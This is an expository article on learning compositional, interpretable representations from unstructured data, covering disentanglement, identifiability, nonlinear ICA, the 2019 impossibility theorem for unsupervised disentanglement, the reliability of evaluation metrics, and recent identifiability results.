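# Learning compositional representations from unstructured data

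## What does it mean to learn a compositional representation from unstructured data?

A compositional representation describes data in terms of separate variables that a person can understand and the interactions between those variables. For a photograph of a room, the variables might be the objects, their colours and their positions, and the interactions would include one object standing in front of another. Unstructured data, such as pixels, sound or running text, do not come with these variables listed. Learning a compositional representation from such data means getting a machine to identify the variables and their interactions from the raw observations, with as little human guidance as possible.

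The subject belongs to representation learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system finds useful features of its data instead of receiving them from an engineer. Neural networks do this very well, but the features usually come as long lists of numbers, and a person who looks at one number in the list can seldom tell what it stands for. Tull, Lorenz and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI*, gave the harder problem, that of learning parts which have a meaning and combine in a known way, the name "compositional representation learning". (XAI is short for explainable AI. The authors work at Quantinuum, a quantum-computing company that also does AI research.)

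### One scene, described in three ways

A 64 by 64 pixel image of a simple scene, such as a red cube beside a blue sphere on a plain floor, consists of 12,288 numbers, three per pixel for red, green and blue. These numbers are the unstructured description. They record the whole image, but no single number represents the cube. *Towards Interpretable Deep Generative Models via Causal Representation Learning* (Moran and Aragam, 2025) likewise observes that, in images generally, changing one pixel is rarely meaningful, and the things worth changing are factors such as colour, shape and size.

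A second description lists those factors.

| Object | Shape | Colour | Size | Left–right position | Distance from camera |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cube | red | 10 cm | 20 cm left of centre | 80 cm |
| 2 | sphere | blue | 12 cm | 15 cm right of centre | 110 cm |

With the brightness of the lamp added, eleven entries replace 12,288 numbers, provided that the floor, the camera and everything else stay fixed.

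The list alone is not enough to redraw the image. Drawing the cube and the sphere separately and then adding the two pictures gives the right result only while the objects stand apart. If the cube slides to the right, it hides part of the sphere because it is nearer, so the sphere must contribute nothing at those pixels. If the sphere is polished, it reflects the cube as a red patch whose position depends on where the cube is. A third description therefore keeps the variables and adds the rules by which they jointly produce the image. Variables can also affect one another before the image is produced, as when the cube bumps into the sphere and moves it.

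### From pixels to variables and back

A latent variable is a quantity, such as the cube's distance, that nobody observes directly but that helps to produce the pixels the camera records. Moran and Aragam write $z$ for the latent variables, $x$ for the observation and $f$ for the generator, the unknown function that turns $z$ into $x$. In the simplest case, $x = f(z)$. For the cube and the sphere, $f$ stands for everything that light, surfaces and lens do to turn the scene into the image.

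An encoder is a learned function, usually a neural network, that works in the opposite direction, taking an image and returning values for the model's variables. An autoencoder trains the encoder using only the images. It pairs the encoder with a decoder, the model's own version of the generator, and training adjusts both until decoding an encoded image gives back something close to the original. If the code that the encoder outputs is short, say eleven numbers, the network cannot pass the pixels straight through and has to exploit regularities in the scenes.

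A variational autoencoder, or VAE, adds probability. For each image its encoder returns a range of plausible codes, and training pulls these ranges towards a fixed distribution $\sigma$, the prior, which is typically a bell curve. In the notation of Tull and colleagues, with $e$ for the encoder and $d$ for the decoder, training minimises the average of

$$D_{KL}(e(x), \sigma) - \log d(x \mid z)$$

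over images $x$ from the data and codes $z$ drawn from $e(x)$. The first term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the encoder's range for an image lies from the prior. The second shrinks as the decoder gives the true image a higher probability. After training, the model can also make new images: draw a code from the prior and decode it.

This formula has no terms for cubes or colours, so a VAE can reach a low loss with variables that mean nothing to people. Tull and colleagues remark that the space of codes often has no interpretation.

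### What makes a set of variables the right one

A representation is disentangled if each of its variables captures exactly one underlying factor. *Learning by Analogy* (2025) requires each learned variable to contain complete information about one true factor and no information about the others.

Ordinary training tends not to enforce the second condition, because a model can reconstruct its data without meeting it. For example, a model might learn $u = p + b$ and $v = p - b$ instead of the cube's position $p$ and the lamp's brightness $b$. A decoder could still redraw every image perfectly, because $p = (u+v)/2$ and $b = (u-v)/2$. But raising $u$ by one while holding $v$ fixed moves the cube by half a unit and brightens the lamp by half a unit. *DSReg* (2026) uses a case of this kind to show that a representation that mixes position with lighting predicts the scene as well as one that separates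 them, but a controller that may change only one variable cannot move the object without also changing the light.

An older definition, which Tull and colleagues restate in their own framework, uses symmetries. Each factor has its own group of transformations, such as shifts for position and rotations of the colour wheel for colour, and a shift must not change the colour variable.

Disentanglement is a property of one trained model. Identifiability is a property of a whole set-up, meaning the type of model plus the assumptions about the data: it holds if the data fix the latent variables, so that every model which fits perfectly must have found them up to harmless changes. *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* (2026) writes the harmless changes as

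$$Z_j = \psi_j\big(Z^*_{\pi(j)}\big),$$

where the $Z^*$ are the true variables, the $Z$ are the learned ones, $\pi$ reorders them and each $\psi_j$ is a reversible function of a single variable. The cube's size may turn up as variable 7 where the table has it in third place, or in inches, or on a logarithmic scale. The mixture $u$ fails this test, since no function of one true variable equals it. For variables that take a few discrete values, *Discrete Causal Representation Learning* (2026) permits reordering and a relabelling of the values, so that one model may code red as 1 and another may code it as 2.

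A weaker form of identifiability applies to blocks. The model separates everything about the cube from everything about the sphere, but may mix size with colour inside each block. How much identifiability is possible depends on the assumptions, and an impossibility theorem rules it out when there are none. Moran and Aragam explain that this is because two generative models with quite different internals can assign exactly the same probabilities to the data.

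*Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two properties that are easy to confuse. Statistical identifiability means that repeated training runs arrive at the same representation, and structural identifiability means that the representation matches the unobserved truth. A model that arrived at $u$ and $v$ on every run would have only statistical identifiability. Nelson and colleagues also consider perfect recovery unrealistic for modern models, and they define versions of both properties that allow error up to a tolerance $\epsilon$. This standard seems right for images, because even a good encoder will misjudge the distance of a half-hidden sphere.

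In a model of a scene with several objects, a slot is a block of latent variables set aside for one object or concept, like the five columns that describe each object in the table above. It does not matter which slot holds the cube. *LinSlot* (2026) models the content of each slot as a sum of contributions from separate factors, so that colour and shape would each add their own part. Different slots can affect the same pixels. In an experiment in *Mechanistic Independence* (2025), each slot has three latent dimensions, and some outputs depend on two neighbouring slots. The overlap ranges from none to half, as a crude model of objects that hide or touch one another.

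Compositional generalisation is the ability to handle new combinations of familiar parts. For example, a model that has seen red cubes, red spheres and blue spheres should cope with its first blue cube. Tull and colleagues distinguish this ability from compositional structure, which is how a model's internal parts fit together. A network might draw a blue cube correctly without having any variable for colour. Tull and colleagues expect explicit structure to help with compositional generalisation, but they leave the exact link between the two as an open question.

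### Models as wires and boxes

To say what "structure" means for any model at all, Tull and colleagues use string diagrams, a notation from category theory, which is the mathematics of processes and how they combine. A wire stands for a variable. A box stands for a process that takes some variables in and puts others out, and boxes can follow one another or sit side by side. (The paper calls the boxes generators, in a wider sense of the word than the one above.)

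A compositional model then has two layers. The abstract structure consists of the wires, the boxes, every diagram that can be built from them, and any equations that must hold between diagrams. The concrete implementation assigns each wire a set of possible values and each box an operation, such as a neural network, a table of probabilities or a quantum circuit. This assignment must be a functor, a map that preserves composition, so the behaviour of a whole diagram follows from the behaviour of its boxes and how they are wired together.

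In the running example, a diagram could have one wire each for the cube, the sphere and the lamp. Two "draw" boxes would each take one object and the lamp, and output a layer of pixels with a distance for each pixel. A "merge" box would keep the nearer surface at every pixel, so that nearer objects hide farther ones. Reflection would need another box that takes both objects as inputs. A programmer could fill these boxes with graphics code, or training could fill them with neural networks, without changing the diagram.

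An interpretation is something extra that a person supplies, and it has two parts. The abstract interpretation names the wires and boxes, such as calling a variable "brightness". The concrete interpretation gives meanings to the values, for example that 0 is dark and 1 is bright. Tull and colleagues describe a small model of how slippery the floor outside a house gets. The abstract interpretation names its five variables (season, rain, sprinkler, wetness and slipperiness) and its four boxes, such as "average rainfall" for the box that leads from season to rain. In the concrete interpretation, a sprinkler value of 1 means "on" and a rain value of 3 means three millimetres.

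The two parts must agree with each other, and either may cover only some of the model. For example, we can know that a variable encodes colour without knowing which values correspond to which shades. A value's meaning also depends on its wire, so 0.5 can be a moderate brightness on one wire and a moderate size on another. Tull and colleagues call a model compositionally interpretable when every variable and every box has at least an abstract interpretation. Decision trees and linear models with named inputs meet this definition, as do causal models with named variables.

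Tull and colleagues leave it to the researcher or user to decide what makes a term "human-friendly", in keeping with the usual view that interpretability is partly subjective. This is reasonable, but it means we cannot use their definition to decide whether a learned variable is close enough to what people mean by "colour".

Drawing a neural network as a diagram does not make it interpretable. Any network can be drawn correctly with a wire for every number and a box for every neuron, but the diagram is enormous and its parts have no known meaning. A diagram of a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, shows where each attention head sits (the component that relates words in a text to one another) but not what it is for. Even a linear model, whose weights a reader can understand when its inputs are columns for age and salary, may not be interpretable as a layer deep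 inside a network, where its inputs have no known meaning. Tull and colleagues therefore distinguish a black box, whose workings are hidden, from an opaque model, whose workings are fully visible but can't be understood.

### Where the structure comes from

People sometimes write the structure by hand, as when they name the columns in a table of staff records. For text, parsing software can supply a grammatical structure that converts into a diagram. The photograph of the cube and the sphere comes with neither kind of structure. Tull and colleagues end their paper by asking how a model that learns from unstructured data can acquire interpretable variables and processes. They expect a range of approaches that differ in how much supervision people provide, and they call the general problem "a holy grail for structured AI".

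They think that it is "perhaps naive" to expect human variables from a model that has received no human concepts or knowledge in any form, and that the aim should be to reduce this input as far as possible. They give no argument for the first claim alongside it, but an earlier part of the paper contains a reason, taken from Freiesleben and colleagues. A network optimised for one task need not divide the world as people do. For example, a classifier that only has to detect whether a scene contains a sphere can ignore the colour of the cube. This is a good reason not to count on human variables turning up, but it does not prove that they never will, and the answer may well differ for a network that has to predict everything in its data.

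In the Conceptual VAE, an example from the paper, the variables have names because people supplied them. The model learns from images of simple two-dimensional shapes, and its designers chose in advance the four variables in its code, which are shape, colour, position and size. They also attached concept labels such as "red" or "square" to the training images, and each label changes the prior that the encoder's output moves towards.

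The best-developed part of the field is causal representation learning. Lorenz and Tull (2026), in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, describe its goal as learning the appropriate causal variables and relations directly from raw data, without fully knowing how many variables there are. In terms of wires and boxes, it is the special case in which every box is a causal mechanism, a rule that gives the probabilities of a variable's values from the values of its direct causes. The collision between the cube and the sphere fits this description. The general problem also includes kinds of composition that need not be causal, such as an adjective modifying a noun.

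### Three tasks

The problem contains three tasks, which call for different methods and can succeed or fail separately.

1. Finding the variables: getting from 12,288 pixel values to quantities that correspond one to one with the cube's colour, the sphere's position and so on.
2. Finding the interactions: learning that the nearer object hides the farther one, that the shiny sphere reflects the cube, and that a collision changes both positions.
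3. Matching to human concepts: establishing that the fourth variable is what people call colour, and that its low values are reds.

The interactions depend on the choice of variables. The rule "the nearer object hides the farther one" is short when each object's distance has its own variable, but complicated when the model's variables mix distance with brightness. Matching can fail even when the other two tasks succeed. For example, a model might describe the cube's colour with two numbers that follow the physics of its paint and are separate from everything else, without either number corresponding to a word such as "red".

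Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, who build on the definitions of Tull and colleagues, arrive at a similar division by way of information theory. They measure an explanation by the number of bits needed to write it down, and split the total into two costs:

$$L = L^{rep} + L^{int}.$$

The cost $L^{rep}$ covers describing the parts and how they connect. It depends only on the model, so a computer can try to minimise it. The cost $L^{int}$ covers matching the parts to the reader's concepts, and it grows as the parts differ more from those concepts. Gauderis and colleagues observe that research has mostly succeeded in lowering $L^{rep}$, because restructuring a model is more tractable than the subjective side of the problem. They also warn that the two goals can conflict, since a more compact description may consist of parts that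 are harder to name.

Human labels are useful because they serve two of the tasks at once. Someone who marks a thousand images "red" or "blue" helps the model isolate colour and also names the variable. A method without labels may still isolate colour, but someone still has to name the variable.

### What people could inspect

Much of the interest in a solution comes from wanting to check what AI systems are doing. Quantinuum (2024), in its own summary of the research, names finance, healthcare and pharmaceuticals as fields where people must answer for decisions and cannot easily do so if they cannot interpret the model. The usual tools explain a finished model's outputs from the outside. Moran and Aragam object that such explanations may not reflect what the model computes, and they see this as a reason to build models whose parts can be interpreted from the start.

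Readable parts let us draw firmer conclusions about a model. If a diagram has no path from a variable to an output, the variable cannot affect that output. An ordinary neural network offers no such guarantee, because typically every input connects to every output. We can also replace a single box in the diagram and see what changes. *Towards a Comparative Framework for Compositional AI Models* (2025) reports a modest success of this kind with a small language model whose wiring follows the grammar of the text. Examining the learned parts showed that the model was answering a more general question than its designers had intended, which explained why its accuracy fell as the stories grew longer.

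Lorenz and Tull study another approach, which keeps the opaque network in use and pairs it with a readable causal model. The readable model counts as an abstraction of the network if interventions on the two have matching effects. A person or procedure still has to come up with the readable variables.

A readable model can still mislead people about the world. In an example from Tull and colleagues, a bank tells a rejected applicant that they would have got the loan with two pets and a salary £5,000 higher. That may accurately describe the bank's model, but buying two pets does not make anyone more likely to repay a loan.

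## Why can the right variables not be read off the data alone?

A model can reconstruct every image from variables that mix the cube's position with the lamp's brightness, so good reconstruction is no evidence that it has found the right variables. Also requiring the variables to be statistically independent, so that knowing one gives no information about the other, is nearly enough to identify the right ones when the data are simple weighted sums of their factors. It is not enough for images. Even if position and brightness vary independently in the world, the wrong variables can be independent too, for a mathematical reason that dates from the 1950s.

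### A rotation that leaves no trace

Suppose that a set of images varies in only two ways, the size $s$ and the brightness $b$ of an object. We measure both in standard deviations from their average, and each follows the standard Gaussian distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Because they are independent, their joint density is the product of two bell curves:

$$p(s,b) = \frac{1}{2\pi}\, e^{-(s^2+b^2)/2}.$$

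The density depends on $s$ and $b$ only through $s^2+b^2$, the squared distance from the origin. A plot of many images as points would show a perfectly round cloud, which looks the same from every angle. Now rotate the cloud by 45 degrees:

$$u = \frac{s-b}{\sqrt2}, \qquad v = \frac{s+b}{\sqrt2}.$$

An object of average brightness that is one standard deviation larger than average has $(s,b) = (1,0)$, and the rotation sends it to about $(0.71, 0.71)$. Rotation leaves every point's distance from the origin unchanged, so $u$ and $v$ have the same joint density as $s$ and $b$ and are also independent standard Gaussians.

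Let $f$ be the true generator, which produces an image from $s$ and $b$. Another generator can take $u$ and $v$, rotate them back by 45 degrees and then apply $f$. At $(0.71, 0.71)$ it outputs the same image that $f$ outputs at $(1,0)$, and it outputs each image as often as $f$ does, so no number of images can show which generator is the true one. The two differ only in their variables, and $u$ and $v$ each mix size with brightness.

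Any angle that is not a multiple of 90 degrees would work as well as 45, giving another mixture with the same properties, so there are infinitely many alternative sets of variables. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, trace the problem to factor analysis, a much older statistical method, where it is called factor rotation. They add that many deep generative models, including VAEs, have the same problem because they assume Gaussian latent variables.

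### When independence is enough

Independent component analysis (ICA) is the branch of statistics that tries to recover independent variables from mixtures of them. In linear ICA, each observed signal is a weighted sum of hidden sources, $x = As$, where $A$ is a matrix of unknown weights. A typical use is to separate a few signals using several recordings that mix them in different proportions.

In linear ICA, the observed signals determine the sources up to their order, scale, sign and a constant shift, unless the sources are Gaussian (Forré, 2026, *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis*). Gaussian sources can be rotated freely, as size and brightness were above.

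Requiring independence can rule out a rotation when the variables have other distributions, such as a uniform one. If $s$ and $b$ are each spread evenly between $-1$ and $1$, the points fill a square. A rotation by 45 degrees turns the square into a diamond, and the new variables $u$ and $v$ are no longer independent, because when $u$ is close to its maximum of 1.41, $v$ has to be close to zero.

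Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti describe a practical method that follows from this. By the central limit theorem, a sum of independent quantities tends to be closer to a Gaussian (a bell curve) than the quantities themselves. So one can find the sources by searching for the weighted combinations of the observed signals that are as far from Gaussian as possible.

They also give a short proof. If a rotation $A$ of independent sources produces independent variables, then $A^\top D A$ must be diagonal, where the diagonal matrix $D$ holds the second derivatives of the sources' log-densities. Each of these derivatives is constant if and only if its source is Gaussian. If every source is a standard Gaussian, $D$ is a multiple of the identity matrix, so $A^\top D A$ is diagonal for any rotation. If the sources are not Gaussian, we can pick a point at which the entries of $D$ all differ, and then $A$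 can only reorder the sources and flip their signs. This still holds if just one source is Gaussian, because there is no other Gaussian source to mix it with. Darmois and Skitovich proved the underlying result in the 1950s, and Comon brought it to signal processing in 1994.

### Curved mixtures

Images are not weighted sums of their factors. As the red cube slides to the right, a given pixel changes from the colour of the floor to red and back, which no linear function of position can reproduce. ICA for images would therefore need a nonlinear generator, and with a nonlinear generator, independence is no longer enough to identify the factors.

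Darmois gave the construction in 1952. For any two variables $x_1$ and $x_2$, define

$$g(\xi_1, \xi_2) = P(x_2 < \xi_2 \mid x_1 = \xi_1).$$

This replaces $x_2$ with its percentile among the cases that have the same $x_1$. For example, height and weight are related. If we replace each person's weight with their weight percentile among people of the same height, the percentile is spread evenly from 0 to 100 at every height, so it is independent of height. Together, height and this percentile preserve all the original information. But weight and a person's height percentile among people of the same weight would work equally well, and so would countless other pairs.

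*Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner, 2018) points out the absurd consequence that any observed variable, such as the value of the top left pixel in a photograph, could count as an independent component. Assumptions about the shape of the distributions do not help, because a nonlinear model can stretch each variable separately until it has the assumed distribution.

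Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1999), in *Nonlinear independent component analysis*, showed that there are always infinitely many solutions if the functions that mix the sources are unrestricted, and they showed how to construct families of these solutions. The paper also contains a positive result, which Hyvärinen describes in *Publications*, an annotated list of papers, as an identifiable version obtained "by strongly restricting the nonlinearity".

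### The theorem of 2019

Machine-learning researchers returned to the problem in the 2010s, usually without trying to prove, as ICA researchers had, that their methods recovered the true variables. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019) restated the difficulty in machine-learning terms in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*. Their proof makes the rotation work even for uniform factors by converting them to Gaussian variables, rotating those, and converting back.

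Suppose size and brightness are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, so each value is a percentile. Take an object at the 84th percentile for size and the 50th for brightness.

1. Convert each percentile to the matching value on a bell curve. The 84th percentile lies about one standard deviation above the mean and the 50th lies at the mean, so $(0.84, 0.50)$ becomes $(1, 0)$.
2. Rotate by 45 degrees, which gives $(0.71, 0.71)$.
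3. Convert back to percentiles. A value 0.71 standard deviations above the mean is at the 76th percentile, so the result is $(0.76, 0.76)$.

Applying these steps to every object produces two new variables that are again uniform and independent. They fill the same square as before, but each depends on both size and brightness. *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (Gresele, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2021) calls this transformation a "rotated-Gaussian" map.

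The theorem covers any number of factors $d > 1$ and any distribution of independent factors with a density, $p(\mathbf z) = \prod_i p(z_i)$. It states that there are infinitely many reversible functions $f$, from the set of possible factor values to itself, such that

$$\frac{\partial f_i(\mathbf u)}{\partial u_j} \neq 0 \ \text{ for all } i, j \text{ and almost every } \mathbf u, \qquad P(\mathbf z \le \mathbf u) = P(f(\mathbf z) \le \mathbf u) \ \text{ for all } \mathbf u.$$

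The condition on the derivatives means that every new variable changes when any of the old ones changes, which Locatello and colleagues call complete entanglement. The condition on the probabilities means that the new variables have the same joint distribution as the old ones.

The proof writes out the three steps as a formula:

$$f = g^{-1} \circ h^{-1} \circ A \circ h \circ g.$$

Here $g$ turns each factor into its percentile, $h$ turns percentiles into Gaussian values, and $A$ is a rotation or reflection whose matrix has no zero entries. Since $g$ and $h$ treat each variable separately, only $A$ mixes them, and by the chain rule each derivative is a non-zero multiple of an entry of $A$. The paper constructs the infinite family by taking $A = I - 2\mathbf v\mathbf v^\top$, where $\mathbf v$ is a vector of length one whose first entry is $\sqrt\alpha$ and whose other entries are all equal.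 Every $\alpha$ between 0 and 0.5 gives a different matrix.

Suppose a method is given only images and returns perfectly disentangled variables $\mathbf z$. A second generator, built on $f(\mathbf z)$, yields the same images with the same probabilities. If the second generator had been the true one, the method would have received the same data and returned the same variables, and they would have been completely wrong. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020) stress in *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that this holds even with infinite data. When learning from labels, by contrast, some very simple methods are sure to approach the right answer as examples accumulate.

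The paper describes its result as "perhaps unsurprisingly" true, and the result was unsurprising to anyone who knew the ICA literature. The paper adds to the 1999 result an explicit construction in which every variable mixes all the factors. The proof assumes independent factors, though the authors expect a similar result for dependent ones.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem rules out a guarantee that holds for every possible generator, but success may still be possible when we know something true about the generator, as in linear ICA. With two uniform factors and a linear generator, the three-step map still exists. But the map is curved, so the rival generator that undoes it is not linear, and we can discard it if we know that the true generator is linear.

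The model needs an inductive bias so that training arrives at one solution among the many that fit the data. The data must also satisfy the assumption behind that bias, or training will arrive just as reliably at a wrong solution. Labels, or weaker signals such as the order of frames in a video, can also supply information that the images lack.

The theorem also does not determine which solution a network will reach in practice. It compares generators only by the probabilities they assign to images, and two generators that assign the same probabilities may differ greatly in complexity. A decoder for $u$ and $v$ has to undo the rotation before it can generate an image, so a training procedure that favours simple functions might well learn size and brightness instead. Experiments were needed to find out whether popular methods had a helpful bias of this kind.

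### The beta-VAE and its relatives

In 2019 the leading methods for unsupervised disentanglement were all variants of the VAE. The beta-VAE, which Higgins and colleagues introduced in 2017, takes the VAE's loss and multiplies the term that pulls codes towards the prior by a number $\beta$ greater than 1:

$$\beta\, D_{KL}(e(x), \sigma) - \log d(x \mid z).$$

The variables in the prior are independent of one another, so a stronger pull towards it should make the learned variables more independent. It also limits how much information a code can carry. Both effects are visible when we average the divergence over all images and split it:

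$$\mathbb E_x\big[D_{KL}(e(x), \sigma)\big] = I(x; z) + D_{KL}(q(z), \sigma).$$

The first part, the mutual information, measures how much a code reveals about its image. In the second part, $q(z)$ is the distribution of codes over the whole data set.

The relatives of the beta-VAE differ in which part they act on.

- **AnnealedVAE** replaces the penalty with $\gamma\,|D_{KL}(e(x), \sigma) - C|$ and slowly raises the target $C$ during training. Burgess and colleagues reasoned that a network with little capacity will first encode the factor that most improves reconstruction, and can then take up the others one at a time.
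- **FactorVAE** and **beta-TCVAE** leave the ordinary VAE loss in place and add a penalty on the total correlation, $D_{KL}(q(z), \prod_j q(z_j))$, which is zero exactly when the learned variables are independent. Kim and Mnih, who proposed FactorVAE, argued that there was no good reason to penalise the mutual information as well. The two methods estimate the total correlation in different ways.
- **DIP-VAE-I** and **DIP-VAE-II** push the covariances between learned variables towards zero and their variances towards one. Version I applies this to the average code for each image, and version II to codes drawn at random from the encoder's ranges.

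In the rotation example, $u$ and $v$ have zero total correlation, as do $s$ and $b$, so a penalty on dependence cannot favour the right pair. If these methods find the right variables, something else in them must be responsible.

### Twelve thousand models

Locatello and colleagues compared all six methods using the same network architecture and ten latent variables in every model. They tried six strengths of the penalty for each method and trained each combination 50 times on each of seven data sets, for a total of more than 12,000 models. Each of the 50 runs used a different random seed, the number that fixes the random choices in training. Four of the data sets were dSprites, which contains simple two-dimensional shapes, and three variants of it with added colour, noise or patches of Munch's *The Scream*. The other three, Cars3D, SmallNORB and Shapes3D, contain images of objects. The true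 factors behind every image are known, so the researchers could score each model on six measures of disentanglement.

A widely used measure is Eastwood and Williams's DCI Disentanglement (DCI stands for disentanglement, completeness and informativeness). To compute it, one trains a separate predictor for each true factor, with the learned variables as inputs, and records how much each variable contributes to each prediction. A variable scores 1 if it helps predict only one factor and 0 if it helps equally with all. Its score is one minus the entropy of its contributions, so with two factors, a variable whose contributions split 90 to 10 scores 0.53. The model's score is the average over its variables, with more weight on those that contribute more.

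On average, the choice of method explained only 37% of the variance in the scores. The method and the penalty strength together explained 59%, and the random seed accounted for the rest. No method was consistently the best, and in many cases a run with a poor setting and a lucky seed scored higher than one with a good setting and an unlucky seed.

A user of unsupervised learning cannot tell the good runs from the bad ones, because every measure of disentanglement needs the true factors, which the user does not have. Locatello and colleagues tested quantities that need no labels, such as the reconstruction error and the total correlation, but found no clear relationship between these and disentanglement. They also tried choosing the settings on a data set with labels and using them on another. The table gives the percentage of trials in which a model with settings chosen this way did at least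 as well as a randomly selected model.

| | Same data set | Different data set |
|---|---|---|
| Same measure | 80.7% | 59.3% |
| Different measure | 62.6% | 54.9% |

Choosing at random would give about 50%. Reaching 80.7% requires labels for the data set one wants to disentangle, so that result is of no use without supervision. With a new data set and a new measure, almost all of the advantage disappears. The commentary mentions a proposal by Duan and colleagues to select models by their stability. Checking whether runs agree needs no labels, but a method that consistently favours one particular mixture would also look stable.

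Stronger penalties made the variables in randomly drawn codes less correlated, as intended. However, researchers normally use the average code for each image as its representation, and the variables in the average codes generally became more correlated. The exception was DIP-VAE-I, which penalises correlation between the variables in the average codes.

In a last experiment, Locatello and colleagues tested the common argument that disentanglement should let later systems learn from fewer examples. They trained classifiers to recover the true factors from each representation, and measured efficiency as the accuracy after 100 examples divided by the accuracy after 10,000. Higher disentanglement scores did not reliably come with higher efficiency. The researchers advise caution about this result because few of their models were well disentangled. Their commentary also cites later work that did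 find benefits, for fairness and abstract visual reasoning.

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020) extended the study to over 14,000 models and eight data sets in *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* and reached the same conclusions. This is strong evidence about VAEs with independence penalties on small, mostly artificial images, but it does not show that every unsupervised method would be as unreliable.

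### Can the scores be trusted?

Papers that prove a new identifiability result usually test it with another measure, the mean correlation coefficient (MCC). To compute it, one takes the absolute correlation between every learned variable and every true factor, matches variables to factors one to one so that the total is as high as possible, and averages over the matched pairs. Perfect recovery gives 1, but intermediate values are easy to misread. In the rotation example, each learned variable has a correlation of 0.71 with each factor, so the MCC is 0.71 even though size and brightness are completely mixed.

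Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Guardians?*, tested such measures on encoders they built by hand, so they knew the right scores in advance. They found that MCC can be high for a wrong representation when the true factors are correlated. Suppose the learned variables are $2s + b$ and $s + 2b$, where $s$ is size and $b$ is brightness. If size and brightness are independent, the MCC is 0.89. If their correlation is 0.9, the MCC rises to 0.99, although the encoder mixes the two exactly as much as before. In their experiments, false positives of this kind reached 0.97.

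MCC also rises when there are many learned variables and few test examples, because some variable will then match each factor by chance. Joshi and colleagues tested an encoder that output pure noise. With half as many variables as test examples, it scored 0.83. They consider MCC unreliable once the number of variables exceeds about a tenth of the number of examples. A language model that represents text with 4,096 numbers would need more than 40,000 examples to stay below this limit, but evaluations often use a few hundred.

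DCI has different weaknesses. For a certain kind of mixed encoder, the score rose from about 0.42 to 0.80 as the number of learned variables grew from 1.5 to 10 times the number of factors. The score can also fall close to zero for encoders that mix the factors but lose no information about them. Joshi and colleagues recommend reporting a random encoder's score next to any result.

The findings of Joshi and colleagues do little to weaken the 2019 study, because it did not use MCC, had only ten learned variables per model and computed its scores from thousands of images whose factors mostly varied independently. The findings matter more for realistic data, where factors such as an animal's size and leg length are correlated. It is also unclear how often trained encoders would produce scores this misleading, since Joshi and colleagues used constructed ones.

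### The strongest replies

Every response to the theorem adds an assumption that excludes the rival generators. Nguyen and Fu (2025), in *Diverse Influence Component Analysis*, list several older assumptions, such as that the generator preserves angles, preserves distances locally or consists of flat pieces. Two results from 2026 cover much broader classes of generator and still need no labels.

Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer (2026), in *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, assume that different factors change the image in orthogonal directions, an idea that they take from Gresele and colleagues. In symbols,

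$$\sum_k \frac{\partial f_k}{\partial z_i}\,\frac{\partial f_k}{\partial z_j} = 0 \quad \text{whenever } i \neq j,$$

where $f_k$ is the value of the $k$-th pixel. To check this, nudge one factor slightly and list the change in every pixel, do the same for the other factor, multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the products. The total must be zero. Moving the cube and moving a distant sphere pass easily, because they change different pixels.

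The assumption can expose a rotation. If size and brightness act in orthogonal directions, the total for the mixtures $u$ and $v$ is

$$\sum_k \frac{\partial f_k}{\partial u}\,\frac{\partial f_k}{\partial v} = \frac12\left(\sum_k \left(\frac{\partial f_k}{\partial s}\right)^2 - \sum_k \left(\frac{\partial f_k}{\partial b}\right)^2\right),$$

which is zero only if size and brightness change the image equally strongly. In that special case two Gaussian factors could still rotate unnoticed, and the theorem of Simon and colleagues accordingly allows at most one Gaussian factor when the factors are independent.

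They also prove a version for dependent factors, which requires every combination of factor values to be possible, even if some are rare. Their example is the position of a ball on a rectangular field, described either by its distances along the two sides or by its distance and direction from the centre. Both descriptions have orthogonal directions, but only the first allows all combinations, because the largest distances from the centre occur only toward the corners. Both versions also need a technical condition on how the directions may turn when several factors change together.

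In tests of 720 models on synthetic data, invertible networks failed to recover the factors without the orthogonality constraint, but often recovered them almost perfectly with it. Dependent factors were about as easy to recover as independent ones.

The same idea may explain why VAEs succeed as often as they do. A standard VAE encoder represents uncertainty about each latent variable separately, and earlier work had shown that this pushes the decoder towards orthogonal directions. Simon and colleagues replaced this part of a beta-VAE with a more flexible distribution, which removes the push but keeps the pressure towards independence. The average DCI score fell from 0.19 to 0.10 on dSprites and from 0.53 to 0.18 on Shapes3D, as did four other measures. The scores varied a lot between seeds, but the change was in the same direction throughout. This is good evidence that the pressure towards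 independence does not by itself explain the success of VAEs.

Simon and colleagues present their result as a challenge to the view that unsupervised disentanglement is impossible. But their result assumes that factors act in orthogonal directions, and it is compatible with the 2019 theorem, which applies only when no such assumption is made. Some ordinary factors don't meet this assumption. If a bright cube on a dark floor grows, the pixels along its edge become brighter. A stronger lamp brightens the same pixels. Multiplying the two changes at each pixel and adding up the products gives a number above zero, so the directions for size and brightness are not orthogonal.

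The other result relies on the shape of the factors' distributions. In *Kinks vs. Smoothness*, Manring and Huang (2026) assume that each factor's distribution has a kink. An example is the Laplace distribution, whose density $\frac{1}{2b}e^{-|s-\mu|/b}$, where $b$ is the width, comes to a sharp point at $\mu$. They also assume that the generator and its inverse are real analytic, meaning that near every point they equal their Taylor series. Polynomials, exponentials and cosines are real analytic.

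With two such factors, the joint density has a crease along the line where the first factor takes its central value, and another along the corresponding line for the second. Any other pair of variables with the same distribution must have creases too. A real analytic map between the two pairs can't create or smooth out a crease, so it must map the old creases exactly onto the new ones. Manring and Huang then prove that the map can only reorder the factors, flip their signs and shift them. Requiring the map to be analytic excludes the rotated-Gaussian map, because its conversion from a Laplace to a Gaussian distribution is not analytic at the Laplace density's kink.

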